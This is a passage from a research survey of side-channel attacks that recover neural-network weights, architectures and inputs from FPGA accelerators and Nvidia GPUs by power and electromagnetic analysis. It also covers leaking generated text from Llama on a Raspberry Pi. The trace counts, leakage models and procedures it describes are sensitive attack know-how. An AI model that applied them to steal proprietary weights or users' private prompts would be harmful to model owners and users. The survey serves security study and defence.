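Two other attacks on binarized networks, by Regazzoni and colleagues (2020) and Yli-Mäyry and colleagues (2021), require less prior knowledge. According to Horváth and colleagues, both assume only that the attacker knows the inputs. Both groups first worked out the number and type of layers from the traces, then used DPA to recover the binary weights. To find the kernel size, they applied a t-test to the input. A pixel affects the computation only while the kernel covers it, so the moments at which the traces differ presumably reveal how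 far the kernel reaches. Yli-Mäyry and colleagues recovered the weights with 100% accuracy, the best result in the survey, but they considered only convolution and pooling layers and only square kernels.

Attacks on binarized networks are also the main exception to a pattern that Horváth and colleagues criticise, in which researchers extract the first layer and assume that the rest will follow. Binary weights make it easier to continue to later layers, because an attacker who correctly recovers the sign of every weight in one layer carries no rounding error into the next.

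### Systolic arrays and the weight that comes first

There are 256 possible guesses for each 8-bit weight, and many are hard to tell apart. *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) attacked two systolic arrays on a Spartan-3A FPGA. Each array had nine multiply-and-add units in a 3×3 grid, whereas the same group had attacked a single unit in 2019. The arrays multiplied a 3×3 matrix of random inputs by a 3×3 matrix of weights that the researchers had chosen, and did not run a complete network.

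In the first design, a wavefront array, each unit keeps its own partial sum and adds one product to it per clock cycle, while inputs and weights move through the grid. In the second, which follows Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the weights stay in place and the partial sums move from unit to unit. Both designs store partial sums in registers, so Yoshida and colleagues could use the same method on both. They assumed an attacker who knows the array's design and everything about the network except the weights. Encrypting the weights in memory doesn't help against this attacker, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply.

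The first weight in each sum is the hardest to recover. Its product goes into a register that holds zero, which leads to the ties described in the previous section. In a simulation with a true weight of 22, the guesses 11, 44 and 88 scored almost as high. The problem also appeared on the chip, where the correct guess for a first weight of −92 scored highest after about 200 traces, but only by a small margin, however many traces the researchers added. For the second weight, −20, the correct guess was clearly ahead before 100 traces, because the register already held a nonzero value.

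Yoshida and colleagues used a procedure they call chain CPA to keep a mistake in the first weight from causing errors in the later ones. The attacker keeps several of the best guesses for the first weight, attacks the second weight once for each of them, and then attacks the third in the same way. The attacker then chooses the chain with the highest correlation at the last step. If the attacker keeps four guesses, this takes 256 + 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,304 correlations, compared with 16.8 million for testing every combination of three weights.

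Each set of three weights passes through all three rows of the wavefront array, so the attacker can target each set three times, for nine attacks in total. With 20,000 traces, ordinary CPA succeeded in seven of the nine attacks and chain CPA succeeded in all of them. On the TPU-type array, with 50,000 traces, chain CPA raised the number of successes from five to seven. This determined six of the nine weights and left two possible sets of values for the other three.

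Chain CPA can still confuse a set of weights with a smaller set in the same proportions, as it did with those last three. The true values were −92, −20 and −104. One attempt recovered them, but the other two returned −23, −5 and −26, exactly a quarter of each, so the attacker couldn't identify the right set by majority vote. Because all three weights are divisible by four, the wrong set produces the same partial sums shifted two bits to the right, and nearly the same bits flip. A single odd weight in the set prevents this. For example, halving 22, 46 and 73 would require a weight of 36.5, which the array can't store.

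Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an attacker could load each candidate set onto a second device and compare its outputs with the target's. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet worked out how to confirm individual weights this way.

### Why a second column of units helps

In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) compared a single column of three units with a 3×3 grid. They built both on a SAKURA-G board, with 8-bit weights that stay in place, as in the TPU. Inputs enter the grid from the left and move one unit to the right each clock cycle, while partial sums move down. The attacker knows the inputs and the circuit.

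In the single column, the first weight was again hard to recover. Its true value, 120, ranked only about 50th among the 256 guesses. Li and colleagues kept the 50 best guesses and extended each to the second and third weights, much as in chain CPA. With 20,000 traces, the correct combination (120, 73, −96) ranked first.

They then put the same three weights in the middle column of the grid, with other weights on either side. This time the attack failed to recover them, even with 460,000 traces. It recovered only the three weights in the right-hand column, a third of the nine, which the paper's introduction rounds to 30%.

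| Target | Method | Traces from the target | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | DPA | 20,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Three columns | DPA | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Three columns | DPA after subtracting traces recorded with all weights at zero | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Three columns, simulated without noise | DPA | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Three columns | DPA on one column after another, subtracting each column once it is known | 40,000 | 9 of 9 |

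The attack failed in the same way on simulated traces without noise, so more traces would probably not have helped. The cause was activity in the other columns. When Li and colleagues set the weights of two columns to zero and attacked the third, they recovered each column's weights with at most 30,000 traces.

In the single column, each input is multiplied by one weight and then leaves the array, whereas in the grid it is multiplied by a weight in every column. While the top right unit multiplies an input by its weight, the centre unit processes a partial sum that already contains the same input, multiplied by a different weight one cycle earlier. Li and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 between the numbers of bits that flip in these two units, and zero between units in the same column.

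Averaging over many traces removes activity unrelated to the attacker's predictions, but not the activity of a neighbouring unit that responds to the same input. A wrong guess for one unit may happen to predict activity similar to its neighbour's. The guess then has a real correlation with the traces, and collecting more traces makes that correlation clearer instead of removing it.

The attack that succeeded requires a board identical to the target that the attacker can program. The attacker starts with the right-hand column, where the inputs stop and the weights are easiest to recover. They load the recovered weights onto their own board, set the rest to zero, and record traces with the same inputs. Subtracting these from the target's traces removes most of the right-hand column's contribution, which lets the attacker recover the middle column. They then record and subtract again to recover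 the left-hand column.

The 40,000 traces in the table include only recordings of the target. In the full experiment, Li and colleagues took 60,000 traces from the target and 120,000 from the second board. Each additional column requires another complete set from the attacker's own board, so a 16-column array would need 15 recordings of that board for each recording of the target. The attacker must also recover each column correctly, because subtracting the wrong weights would distort all the remaining traces.

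Li and colleagues also tried other leakage models on the grid. When they used the Hamming weight instead of the Hamming distance, they recovered none of the nine weights, not even those in the right-hand column. Counting the flips of a single bit also failed.

### How many parallel units are too many

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how quickly CPA stops working as the number of multiplication units grows. Their circuit runs on an Artix-7 FPGA and computes several neurons of one layer in parallel. Every unit receives the same input in the same clock cycle and multiplies it by a different 8-bit weight. The attacker measures the power of the whole chip and has no second board whose activity they could subtract.

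With a single unit, Brosch and colleagues still couldn't recover the first weight directly, because loading the next input dominated the power trace at that moment. Instead, they targeted the second partial sum and guessed two weights together, testing 65,536 combinations. About 20,000 traces were enough to identify the right combination, though its correlation of 0.79 was only slightly higher than the 0.77 of the best wrong one.

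With eight units, none of the correct weights scored highest, even after 100,000 traces. Brosch and colleagues had expected a higher limit. In simulations without noise, the attack worked with up to about 15 units, or about ten if it targeted the first product. Weights from a trained network gave much the same result as random ones.

Brier and colleagues' formula doesn't predict this. It implies that a unit's correlation should fall to a quarter among 16 independent units, but in the simulations the right guess for the fourth partial sum levelled off at about 0.43. The right guess therefore does better than the formula suggests, but wrong guesses still score higher because the shared input raises their scores too. The first section's estimate that 64 multipliers would require about 64 times as many traces is far too optimistic for a layer of this kind, and the attack may not work with any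 number of traces.

Shared inputs may also explain why Dubey and colleagues succeeded against a tree with nearly 800 registers. At each stage of an adder tree, each pixel contributes to only one register. Most of the others switch in response to different pixels, so their activity averages out. Because the weights are binary, the attacker also has only 16 guesses to distinguish. The number of parallel operations is therefore not enough to judge how well a circuit protects its weights without also knowing which operations share an input.

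Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing eight or more such units needs an electromagnetic probe small enough to pick up four or fewer of them. For judging other set-ups, they give a minimum signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the variance in the target unit's power divided by the variance in everything else. In the simulations, the attack needed a ratio of at least 0.045 on average.

Li and colleagues' subtraction might get around the limit of eight units, but the attacker must be able to recover one column first. In their grid, that was the column where the inputs stopped. In Brosch and colleagues' circuit, all the units receive the input at once, so it isn't obvious where an attacker would begin.

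Both groups greatly slowed their chips to get clean measurements, Li and colleagues to 1.5 MHz and Brosch and colleagues to 1 MHz. Brosch and colleagues explain that at higher speeds, capacitors on the supply line spread the power drawn in one clock cycle into the next. An attacker who has to measure a product at its normal speed would probably do worse than these results suggest.

### An accelerator with a secret design

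The attacks above targeted circuits that the researchers had built or knew in detail. In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a commercial accelerator, the AMD-Xilinx DPU, whose design the manufacturer encrypts. Customers can load it onto an FPGA and run a CNN on it but can't inspect the circuit.

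The attacker therefore has to reconstruct the hardware before guessing any weights. A network's inputs and outputs come in channels. A colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and a convolution layer produces one output channel for each of its filters. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gongye and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to find out how the DPU divides up an input, how many pixels and channels it processes in parallel, and how it assigns channels to parts of the circuit. From this they learned which values meet in which register and when.

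They then recovered the network's architecture and some of the 8-bit weights in the kernels of its first two layers. Horváth and colleagues note that the attack requires carefully chosen inputs, so it assumes a more capable attacker than one who only knows the inputs.

Brosch and colleagues report that the weight recovery works only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. With two input channels, the circuit processes two products at once, so the attacker has to guess both weights together, from 65,536 combinations instead of 256. The three channels of a colour image give 16.8 million combinations, and deeper layers often have dozens of channels. The alternative is again a probe that can pick out individual units. The attack is strong evidence that encrypting a circuit's design doesn't keep it secret, but it doesn't recover most of the weights in an ordinary CNN.

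In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) also judges that attackers can often recover an architecture reliably, but that extracting weights remains much harder, especially on highly parallel FPGA accelerators.

### Finding out how the circuit divides its work

Horváth and colleagues list two attacks as assuming knowledge of the hardware design, both by Yoshida's group. Dubey and colleagues and Li and colleagues also make this assumption, arguing that hardware designs are usually public and only the weights are secret.

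That is partly true of circuits from FINN, an open-source framework that turns a trained network into an FPGA design. FINN builds dataflow accelerators, in which each layer has its own section of the circuit and all the sections work at once on different inputs. The framework is public, but its users choose the settings. One setting, called folding, determines how many hardware neurons each layer gets, and so whether the layer's neurons have to take turns using them. As Meyers explains, the number of hardware neurons must divide the number of neurons in the layer exactly. A layer of 16 neurons can therefore have only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hardware neurons, which leaves an attacker few possibilities to consider.

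Lomet and colleagues recovered two such settings, the folding and the number of bits per weight, from a small CNN that recognises handwritten digits. They built eight versions of the accelerator on a PYNQ-Z2 board, with four degrees of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, and recorded 800 traces of each with a voltage sensor inside the FPGA. The traces contain a pattern that repeats faster the more parallel the circuit is.

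Each trace had about 129,000 samples. Lomet and colleagues reduced these to a few components with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the traces vary most. They trained classifiers on 5,120 traces and tested them on the other 1,280. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, they identified the settings from a single trace with more than 95% accuracy, in about a third of a second. Averaging four traces removed the remaining errors.

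The conditions were realistic in some respects. The accelerator ran at 100 MHz with every stage busy, a processor on the same chip was running Linux, and the attacker never saw the inputs. However, the attacker already knew the network and only had to choose between eight versions, each with the same settings for every layer. A real design might use different settings for each layer, which would create many more possibilities. The method could supply the hardware knowledge that the weight attacks require, though it does not recover layers or weights itself.

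### Recovering the layers

To recover a network's architecture, attackers look for patterns that a whole layer leaves in the trace, so they don't need to isolate a single register. Yu and colleagues (2020) did this for a BNN on an FPGA, using electromagnetic traces. According to Horváth and colleagues, Yu's team first identified the type of each layer by eye, then narrowed down the remaining details with assumptions about common designs. For example, they considered only kernels of 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7, and assumed that every convolution layer in a network used the same kernel size.

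Yu and colleagues trained a copy with the recovered architecture on the target's outputs for selected inputs, rather than extracting the weights with DPA. This method is called adversarial active learning. Brosch and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The attacker needs the target's scores for all classes, not just the predicted class, and the copy's accuracy differs from the original's.

Buzer (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), both also covered in the survey by Horváth and colleagues, compared traces from CNNs on FPGAs with those of known models and ranked the candidates. This method suits products that contain a standard public network, but it can't identify a network the manufacturer designed itself, because that network isn't among the candidates.

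Every architecture attack in the survey assumes that kernels are square. Most are, but some published networks use other shapes, and an attacker who gets the shape wrong can't go on to recover the weights. Horváth and colleagues therefore tested the assumption on a ZCU104 board, which carries a modern Xilinx FPGA. The length and strength of a convolution layer's trace depend mainly on the number of positions the kernel visits, C, and the total number of multiplications, M:

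C = (i_w − k_w + 1)/s · (i_h − k_h + 1)/s

M = k_h · k_w · C

Here i_w and i_h are the width and height of the input, k_w and k_h are those of the kernel, and s is the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Different kernels can give the same or almost the same C and M.

The first comparison was between a 1×4 and a 2×2 kernel, each with four weights, on a 224×224 image. With a stride of one, the 1×4 kernel is applied at 221 × 224 = 49,504 positions and the 2×2 kernel at 223 × 223 = 49,729, so the numbers of multiplications differ by less than half a percent. The two traces looked almost identical, though a closer look showed a slight difference in timing. An attacker who expected a square kernel would probably have mistaken the 1×4 kernel for a 2×2 one.

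The second comparison was between a 3×4 and a 4×3 kernel on a 28×28 image. The formulas give 650 positions and 7,800 multiplications for both kernels, but the traces were visibly different. A likely reason is that the accelerator handles rows and columns differently when it loads data, which the formulas do not include.

An attacker can therefore drop the assumption of square kernels, but must record reference traces for many more shapes on their own device. It is less clear how reliable this would be, because Horváth and colleagues compared averaged traces for two pairs of kernels and didn't measure how often a classifier would pick the right shape from a longer list.

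## Attacks on GPUs

A GPU runs each layer as a program, and its scheduler orders the threads only at run time. As on FPGAs, an attacker can still recover an architecture from the pattern that a whole layer leaves in the trace, but the single register that DPA needs is much harder to find. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) described in *BarraCUDA* what was, to their knowledge, the first physical attack to recover weights from a GPU, four years after Batina and colleagues recovered them from microcontrollers.

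### Why one partial sum is hard to find

An Nvidia GPU consists of one or more streaming multiprocessors, each with its own schedulers, arithmetic units and registers. A multiprocessor splits its threads into groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp start together and normally execute the same instruction at the same time. The Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for tasks such as image recognition, has a single multiprocessor with 128 arithmetic cores, divided into four units of 32, each with its own registers.

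Up to 128 threads can therefore update a partial sum in the same clock cycle. If they switched independently and the attacker could model only one of them, the correlation would fall to about 9% of its single-thread value under Brier and colleagues' formula, and the attack would need 128 times as many traces. The FPGA experiments by Li and colleagues and by Brosch and colleagues suggest that the correlation could fall further where threads share an input.

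Because of scheduling, a warp may run a few cycles earlier or later from one trace to the next. It may also run in a different unit, in which case the partial sum goes into a different set of registers and may produce a different signal at the probe. Nvidia doesn't publish the rules for assigning warps to units.

If a multiplication is equally likely to fall in any of four clock cycles, the correlation at each cycle drops to a quarter, so the attack needs 16 times as many traces. If the attacker first averages the four cycles, and their noise is independent, the correlation drops only to a half and the attack needs only four times as many. *Kraken* found that averaging over three to five cycles helped, and suggests that scheduling is part of the reason.

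At the Jetson Nano's top speed of 921 MHz, a clock cycle lasts about 1.1 nanoseconds, so an oscilloscope taking ten billion samples a second records only about 11 per cycle. Brosch and colleagues ran their FPGA at 1 MHz, where a cycle lasts about 900 times as long.

The attacker may also not know what the program does. TensorRT, Nvidia's library for running trained networks, is closed-source and picks a ready-made function for each layer. Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, expected DPA to work on GPUs but left it for later work. Besides noise and misaligned traces, the main difficulties they named were parallelism and the lack of information about how the chip multiplies. Both later worked on *BarraCUDA*.

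### Recovering the architecture

In 2021, Chmielewski and Weissbart recorded a small CNN that classifies 32×32 colour photographs, running in PyTorch on a Jetson Nano under Linux. They removed the heatsink and placed a probe above the chip. In the trace, each convolution layer appeared as a long burst, followed by a smaller one for pooling, the step that shrinks the layer's output. Each fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all the previous outputs, appeared as a single peak. When they raised the number of fully connected layers from four to five and then six, the extra peaks were easy to see, although other processes on the computer kept interrupting the network and shifting the peaks in time.

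They could estimate the number of neurons in a layer from its running time, which grew roughly linearly from 30 to 100 neurons. But even after averaging 50 measurements for each size, they could hardly distinguish layers that differed by a single neuron. This is unsurprising given the hardware. The layer they varied has 400 inputs, so an extra neuron adds 400 multiplications. If the 128 cores did nothing but multiply, that would take just over three clock cycles, or about 3.5 nanoseconds. Memory access adds to this time, but the running time of even a simple step varied by about a microsecond from run to run.

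They also timed four activation functions after the first convolution layer, where each function has to process 4,704 values:

| Activation function | Mean time (microseconds) | Range over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.5 | 33–34 |
| Tanh | 36.0 | 34–37 |
| Sigmoid | 43.3 | 41–46 |
| Softmax | 124.5 | 123–127 |

On the 8-bit microcontroller in *CSI NN*, tanh took at least eight times as long as ReLU. On the GPU, tanh took 7% longer than ReLU, and the timing ranges of the two functions meet at 34 microseconds, so an attacker might need several runs to tell them apart. The attacker also has to know how many values the function processes, since the time depends on it. Chmielewski and Weissbart changed one feature at a time in a network they knew. They did not report how often an attacker would correctly reconstruct an unknown network.

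Maia and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise a network's layers in the signal from a cheap magnetic sensor. They trained further networks to estimate each layer's hyperparameters, meaning design choices such as kernel size. These separate estimates can contradict each other. For example, if a layer slides a 4-pixel-wide kernel one pixel at a time, without padding, over an input 32 pixels wide, the output is 29 pixels wide, so estimates of 4 for the kernel width and 28 for the output width can't both be right. Maia and colleagues therefore looked for whole numbers that satisfied such rules across the entire network with the smallest total squared difference from the separate estimates. They applied the method to networks as deep as ResNet-101, an image classifier with about a hundred layers. Because the method works layer by layer, it can be used on a design the attacker hasn't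 seen before, as long as the types of layer are familiar.

Hu and colleagues (2020) also recovered the sequence of layers without relying on a fixed list of complete networks. They inferred the layers from the running time and memory traffic of each program on the GPU, and corrected mistakes using the order in which designers usually stack layers.

*CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, a 2024 paper by the *BarraCUDA* researchers, covers the easier case in which the target is a public design. They ran 15 popular CNNs, including several EfficientNets and MobileNets, on a Jetson Nano and analysed the GPU's emissions during inference. The attacker identifies the target from a list of known networks, as in the FPGA attacks by Buzer and by Sharma and colleagues.

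Liang and colleagues (2022) recovered CNN architectures from GPU emissions at a distance and through obstacles. *Kraken* confirms their observation that a GPU radiates much more strongly at the frequency of its memory than at that of its cores. The memory signal changes with the operations a program carries out, so an attacker can use it to recognise layers. Weights are more likely to show up in the weaker signal from the cores.

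Other attacks use software on a shared machine and need no measuring equipment. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), described by Chmielewski and Weissbart, the attacker runs a program on the GPU that a developer is using to train a network, and times how the GPU switches between the two programs. Attacks on a processor's cache, its small fast memory, target the text a language model handles. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites one that recovered up to 40% of English text. Both kinds of attack require running code alongside the victim's, which a stolen camera or a locked product may not allow. They reveal the model's design or its text rather than individual weights.

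### Sixteen-bit weights on the Jetson Nano

The attacker in *BarraCUDA* has the device, knows the network's architecture and can see its inputs, but must first find out what TensorRT does. TensorRT reveals the name of the function it uses for each layer, so Horváth and colleagues looked up these functions in Nvidia's library files and converted their machine code into readable instructions with a tool from Nvidia's toolkit. A thread prepares 64 registers for partial sums, multiplies and adds, then adds the bias and applies ReLU. The partial sums that DPA needs therefore pass through registers in an order the attacker can work out.

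The code doesn't show when these steps occur in a trace, so Horváth and colleagues located them by adapting the leakage test of Goodwill and colleagues, varying a weight instead of the input. They set every weight in the kernel except one to zero and held the inputs fixed. They then compared traces recorded with the remaining weight fixed to traces recorded with it random. Where the two sets differ, the chip is handling that weight or something computed from it. About 45,000 traces were enough to find such moments for the first weight, and they repeated the test for each of the others.

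Some of the moments are useless for the attack, because the chip also gives off a signal when it merely loads a weight. Horváth and colleagues filtered these out by checking whether the signal correlated with the partial sums. The whole step requires a device on which the attacker can replace the network's weights. The attacker usually can't do this on the target and so needs a second Jetson.

The attacker must then align the traces. Stretching and squeezing each trace to fit a reference helped the researchers find when the leaks occurred, but for the attack they got better results by shifting each whole trace until a chosen pattern matched. In the second layer, the pattern of activity changed from run to run, and they discarded about 60% of the traces.

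The attack then follows the usual CEMA procedure. The weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers, with 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5. Horváth and colleagues tested every value, predicting the partial sum in a single thread and treating all other threads as noise. Both the Hamming weight and the Hamming distance worked as leakage models.

In the first version of the paper, the network had two layers with one kernel each. Each kernel had five random weights and a bias, so there were 12 numbers to recover. For a first weight of −1.22, the top-ranked guess after about 3.2 million traces was −1.212, and the correct value ranked 106th. The correct value ranked first only after more than five million traces. Recovering two weights in the second layer took 800,000 and 1.2 million traces, and recovering the biases took more than ten million.

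The rule of thumb that an attack needs about 28/ρ² traces gives a correlation of about 0.0024 for five million traces. The rule underestimates the traces needed for neural networks, so the actual correlation was probably higher. An attacker who wanted only a working copy, like Batina and colleagues, could have accepted −1.212 much earlier.

### How many traces, and how many weights

Mohammadi and colleagues report in their survey that *BarraCUDA* took around 15 million traces over ten days, or about 17 traces a second. These figures match the paper's first version. The revised version of October 2024 gives a maximum of 20 million traces for the Jetson Nano. It also adds a newer device, the Jetson Orin Nano, which needed only three million traces and about a day of recording. Mohammadi and colleagues also write that the attacker can choose the inputs. The attack in the first version required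 only random inputs that the attacker can see. The revision added chosen inputs for some layers of the Orin Nano.

The number of recovered weights is less clear. The revision replaces the toy network with the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, and its summary lists 9,564 parameters extracted from two layers on the Jetson Nano. But the text describes extracting a kernel from these layers, and the plots show individual weights. Horváth and colleagues may have run the attack 9,564 times, or counted every parameter it could reach. Even 9,564 parameters would be only about 0.2% of EfficientNet-B0's roughly 5.3 million.

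Horváth and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract the full model, though they think a well-funded company or state could do it. With 20 million traces and 35,330 guesses, a single weight requires about 700 billion predictions. They expect that deeper layers would not need more traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. However, Qaiss and colleagues found a loss of variation inside trained networks, which gives some reason to doubt this.

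The paper has since passed peer review, and Horvath and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security in 2025. They had informed Nvidia of the problem in September 2023. Nvidia classed it as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to their systems.

### Eight-bit weights, four at a time

On the Jetson Orin Nano, Horváth and colleagues attacked 8-bit integer weights. In a first layer with a single input channel, each partial sum adds one unknown weight, so the attacker has only 256 values to test. The correct value ranked first after an average of 300,000 traces.

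In another test, the GPU processed 16 inputs together instead of one. The number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough for the attack. The GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once and the rest wait, so the extra threads made the program run longer without adding much noise at any one moment.

Later layers are far more difficult to attack. With 8-bit numbers, the GPU multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds up the products before it stores anything the attacker can model. An attacker without control over the inputs has to guess all four weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. So although each 8-bit weight has far fewer possible values than a 16-bit one, the attack on a typical layer takes more computation. Gongye and colleagues' attack on the AMD accelerator had the same problem when products from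 two input channels were added in one sum.

An attacker who can feed a layer directly can choose inputs that isolate a single weight. If three of the four inputs are zero, their products are also zero, and only one weight is left to guess. Horváth and colleagues tried this on a single fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons. About 300,000 traces were again enough to recover a weight. Because all the neurons receive the same inputs, the attacker can reuse the traces for every neuron.

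In deeper layers the attacker can't set the inputs, but ReLU turns many of them into zeros. The attacker could record ordinary runs and keep only those in which the right three inputs are zero. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one run in eight would be usable, and collecting 300,000 useful traces would take 2.4 million runs. Horváth and colleagues also suggest calculating first-layer inputs that produce zeros in deeper layers, but they didn't establish whether this works in practice.

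The attacker also needs the biases before moving on to the second layer. TensorRT keeps biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers even when the weights are 8-bit integers, and Horváth and colleagues didn't have the computing power to recover them. On the Orin Nano, they extracted weights only from the first layer of EfficientNet-B0.

### Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores, but larger networks rely more on Tensor Cores. *Kraken* reports extracting weights from a program that uses Tensor Cores, which the researchers believe no one had done before. The target was again the Jetson Orin Nano, running a CNN with two layers of 32 kernels. The researchers recovered all 288 of the first layer's 8-bit weights.

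The Orin Nano's silicon is exposed on top, so an attacker doesn't have to open the package. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the researchers used infrared images to locate the GPU's multiprocessors and their registers and decide where to put the probe. Every active multiprocessor leaked some weights, though not necessarily all 288, so an attacker may have to record at several positions.

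The main improvement is in the leakage model. A single Tensor Core instruction in this program applies the same weights to 16 sets of inputs and writes the results to 16 registers. *BarraCUDA* would predict the change in one of these registers. *Kraken* predicts the change in all of them and adds them up:

P = H(s₁ ⊕ s₁′) + H(s₂ ⊕ s₂′) + … + H(s₁₆ ⊕ s₁₆′)

Here, s is the old partial sum in a register and s′ is the new one. All 16 terms depend on the same unknown weight, so the parallel operations that *BarraCUDA* had to treat as noise become part of the signal. If the registers switched independently, the correlation would be four times as high under Brier and colleagues' formula, and the attack would need one sixteenth as many traces.

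Convolution also reuses each weight later in the same run. *Kraken* adds the measurements from two or three of these uses, squares the sum and correlates the result with the sum of the predictions. In one example with three uses, the correct guess ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

The size of *Kraken*'s overall improvement over *BarraCUDA* is unclear. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, compared with "millions" for *BarraCUDA*. But the revised *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same device. *Kraken* did face harder conditions, with Tensor Cores and a clock of 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

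The same instruction also multiplies each set of inputs by the weights of eight different kernels. On Brosch and colleagues' FPGA, CPA failed when eight units shared an input. *Kraken* succeeded despite this sharing, possibly because it used a small probe placed directly over the registers, much as Brosch and colleagues had recommended.

*Kraken* also depends on chosen inputs, because each result combines four weights from a kernel. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero, as Horváth and colleagues had done. They suggest that an attacker could set only two inputs to zero and guess the two remaining weights together, from 65,536 combinations, but they didn't test this. They describe extracting all layers as an open problem, largely because of the computing power it would take.

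### Language models and larger GPUs

Large language models consist mostly of transformer layers, which multiply a list of numbers representing each token (a word or part of a word) by large matrices of weights. These models have far too many weights to extract them all at present. *Kraken* argues that an attacker may not need to, because many developers adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights. An attacker who knows the public model needs to extract only that set.

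To test whether such weights leak at a distance, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. They placed an antenna up to a metre away, with glass in between, and tuned a radio receiver to the GPU's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. The receiver took four million samples a second, about one every 640 clock cycles. The number of tokens the model generated was clearly visible in the signal, because each token requires a complete pass through the network.

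A statistical test also showed that changing a single weight affected the signal. Recovering a weight was harder because each result in a register combines eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them and tried to recover the eighth from 5,106 candidates. They recorded 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, for two million traces in total. They made one attempt on each of three weight matrices, and the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

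These ranks are far better than chance, which would put the right value near the middle of the list, so the signal carries information about the weights. But the attack recovered one weight after assuming that seven others were known, and *Kraken* calls its practical use limited. An attacker who didn't know the other seven could hold their inputs constant and guess their combined contribution as one 32-bit number. That gives about 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight, which would take a lot of computation but is perhaps possible. With a language model, however, the attacker can't hold those inputs constant while varying the eighth, because each token always produces the same list of numbers. *Kraken* concludes that the attacker would have to target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but the researchers don't know exactly how the hardware orders them.

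Neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* tested a data-centre GPU. Horváth and colleagues expect their method to work on one, but with more effort. The attacker would first have to locate every multiprocessor and, if the network used them all, might need several probes recording in parallel. *Kraken* warns that removing the heatsink from a card like the RTX 4090 to make room for a probe could easily damage the card. Researchers have used DPA to recover weights from two small Nvidia computers, including one with Tensor Cores. For transformers, the evidence is a partial proof of concept on a desktop card.

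An attacker may learn more from a language model by targeting the text it generates than by targeting its weights. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered words that Llama 3.2 1B was generating on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer. Because the model didn't run on a GPU, the experiment provides little evidence about GPUs, but it shows that a transformer's data can leak through electromagnetic emission.

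Alhalawani and colleagues target the language model's last step, in which the model multiplies its hidden state, the 2,048 numbers that summarise the text so far, by a matrix to get a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens. This takes about 22.5 milliseconds at the clock speed in the experiment, which gives the attacker a long signal. They recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and trained a neural network to recognise them. The network identified the correct word in 97.2% of cases.

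A second version of the attack estimated the hidden state from the trace and multiplied it by the model's public matrix to rank the entire vocabulary. For words absent from the training data, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. The attack also used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the general meaning of the user's prompt.

The conditions favoured the attacker. For the main set of recordings, the prompt always told the model to say "hello" followed by the target word, so the target word was always the second token. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and had the program send an electrical signal at the start of the last step. A real attacker would have to find that starting point in the trace.

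## Recovering inputs, and measuring from inside a shared FPGA

A network's weights are sometimes public, but the pictures and messages people give it are usually private. A product can encrypt these inputs on their way to the chip, but Horváth and colleagues point out that the chip may have to decrypt them for inference, and the multiplications that leak weights then leak inputs as well.

### One input, one trace

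An attacker trying to recover a weight can record thousands of runs that use it and average out the noise. This usually isn't possible for an input, because it occurs only once and the attacker has a single trace. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, which never films exactly the same frame twice.

A single trace still contains some repetition. If the first layer of an MLP has 200 neurons, the chip multiplies each pixel by 200 different weights. An attacker who knows the architecture can cut the trace into single multiplications and collect the 200 pieces that involve a given pixel. If they also know the weights, they can guess the pixel's value, predict the power for all 200 products and correlate the predictions with the pieces. As a rule of thumb, such an attack needs about 28/ρ² measurements, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and measured power.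 With 200 pieces, ρ must be almost 0.4, which is plausible on a serial microcontroller but not on a chip with many multipliers running at once.

Batina and colleagues attacked an MLP this way in 2019, in separate work from *CSI NN*. The MLP ran on a processor and classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale pixels. According to Horváth and colleagues, Batina's team recovered about seven bits of each 32-bit input value from electromagnetic emission, and assumed that the attacker knows the input's dimensions, the architecture and all the weights. If those weights come from an earlier side-channel attack, any errors in them carry over into the recovered image.

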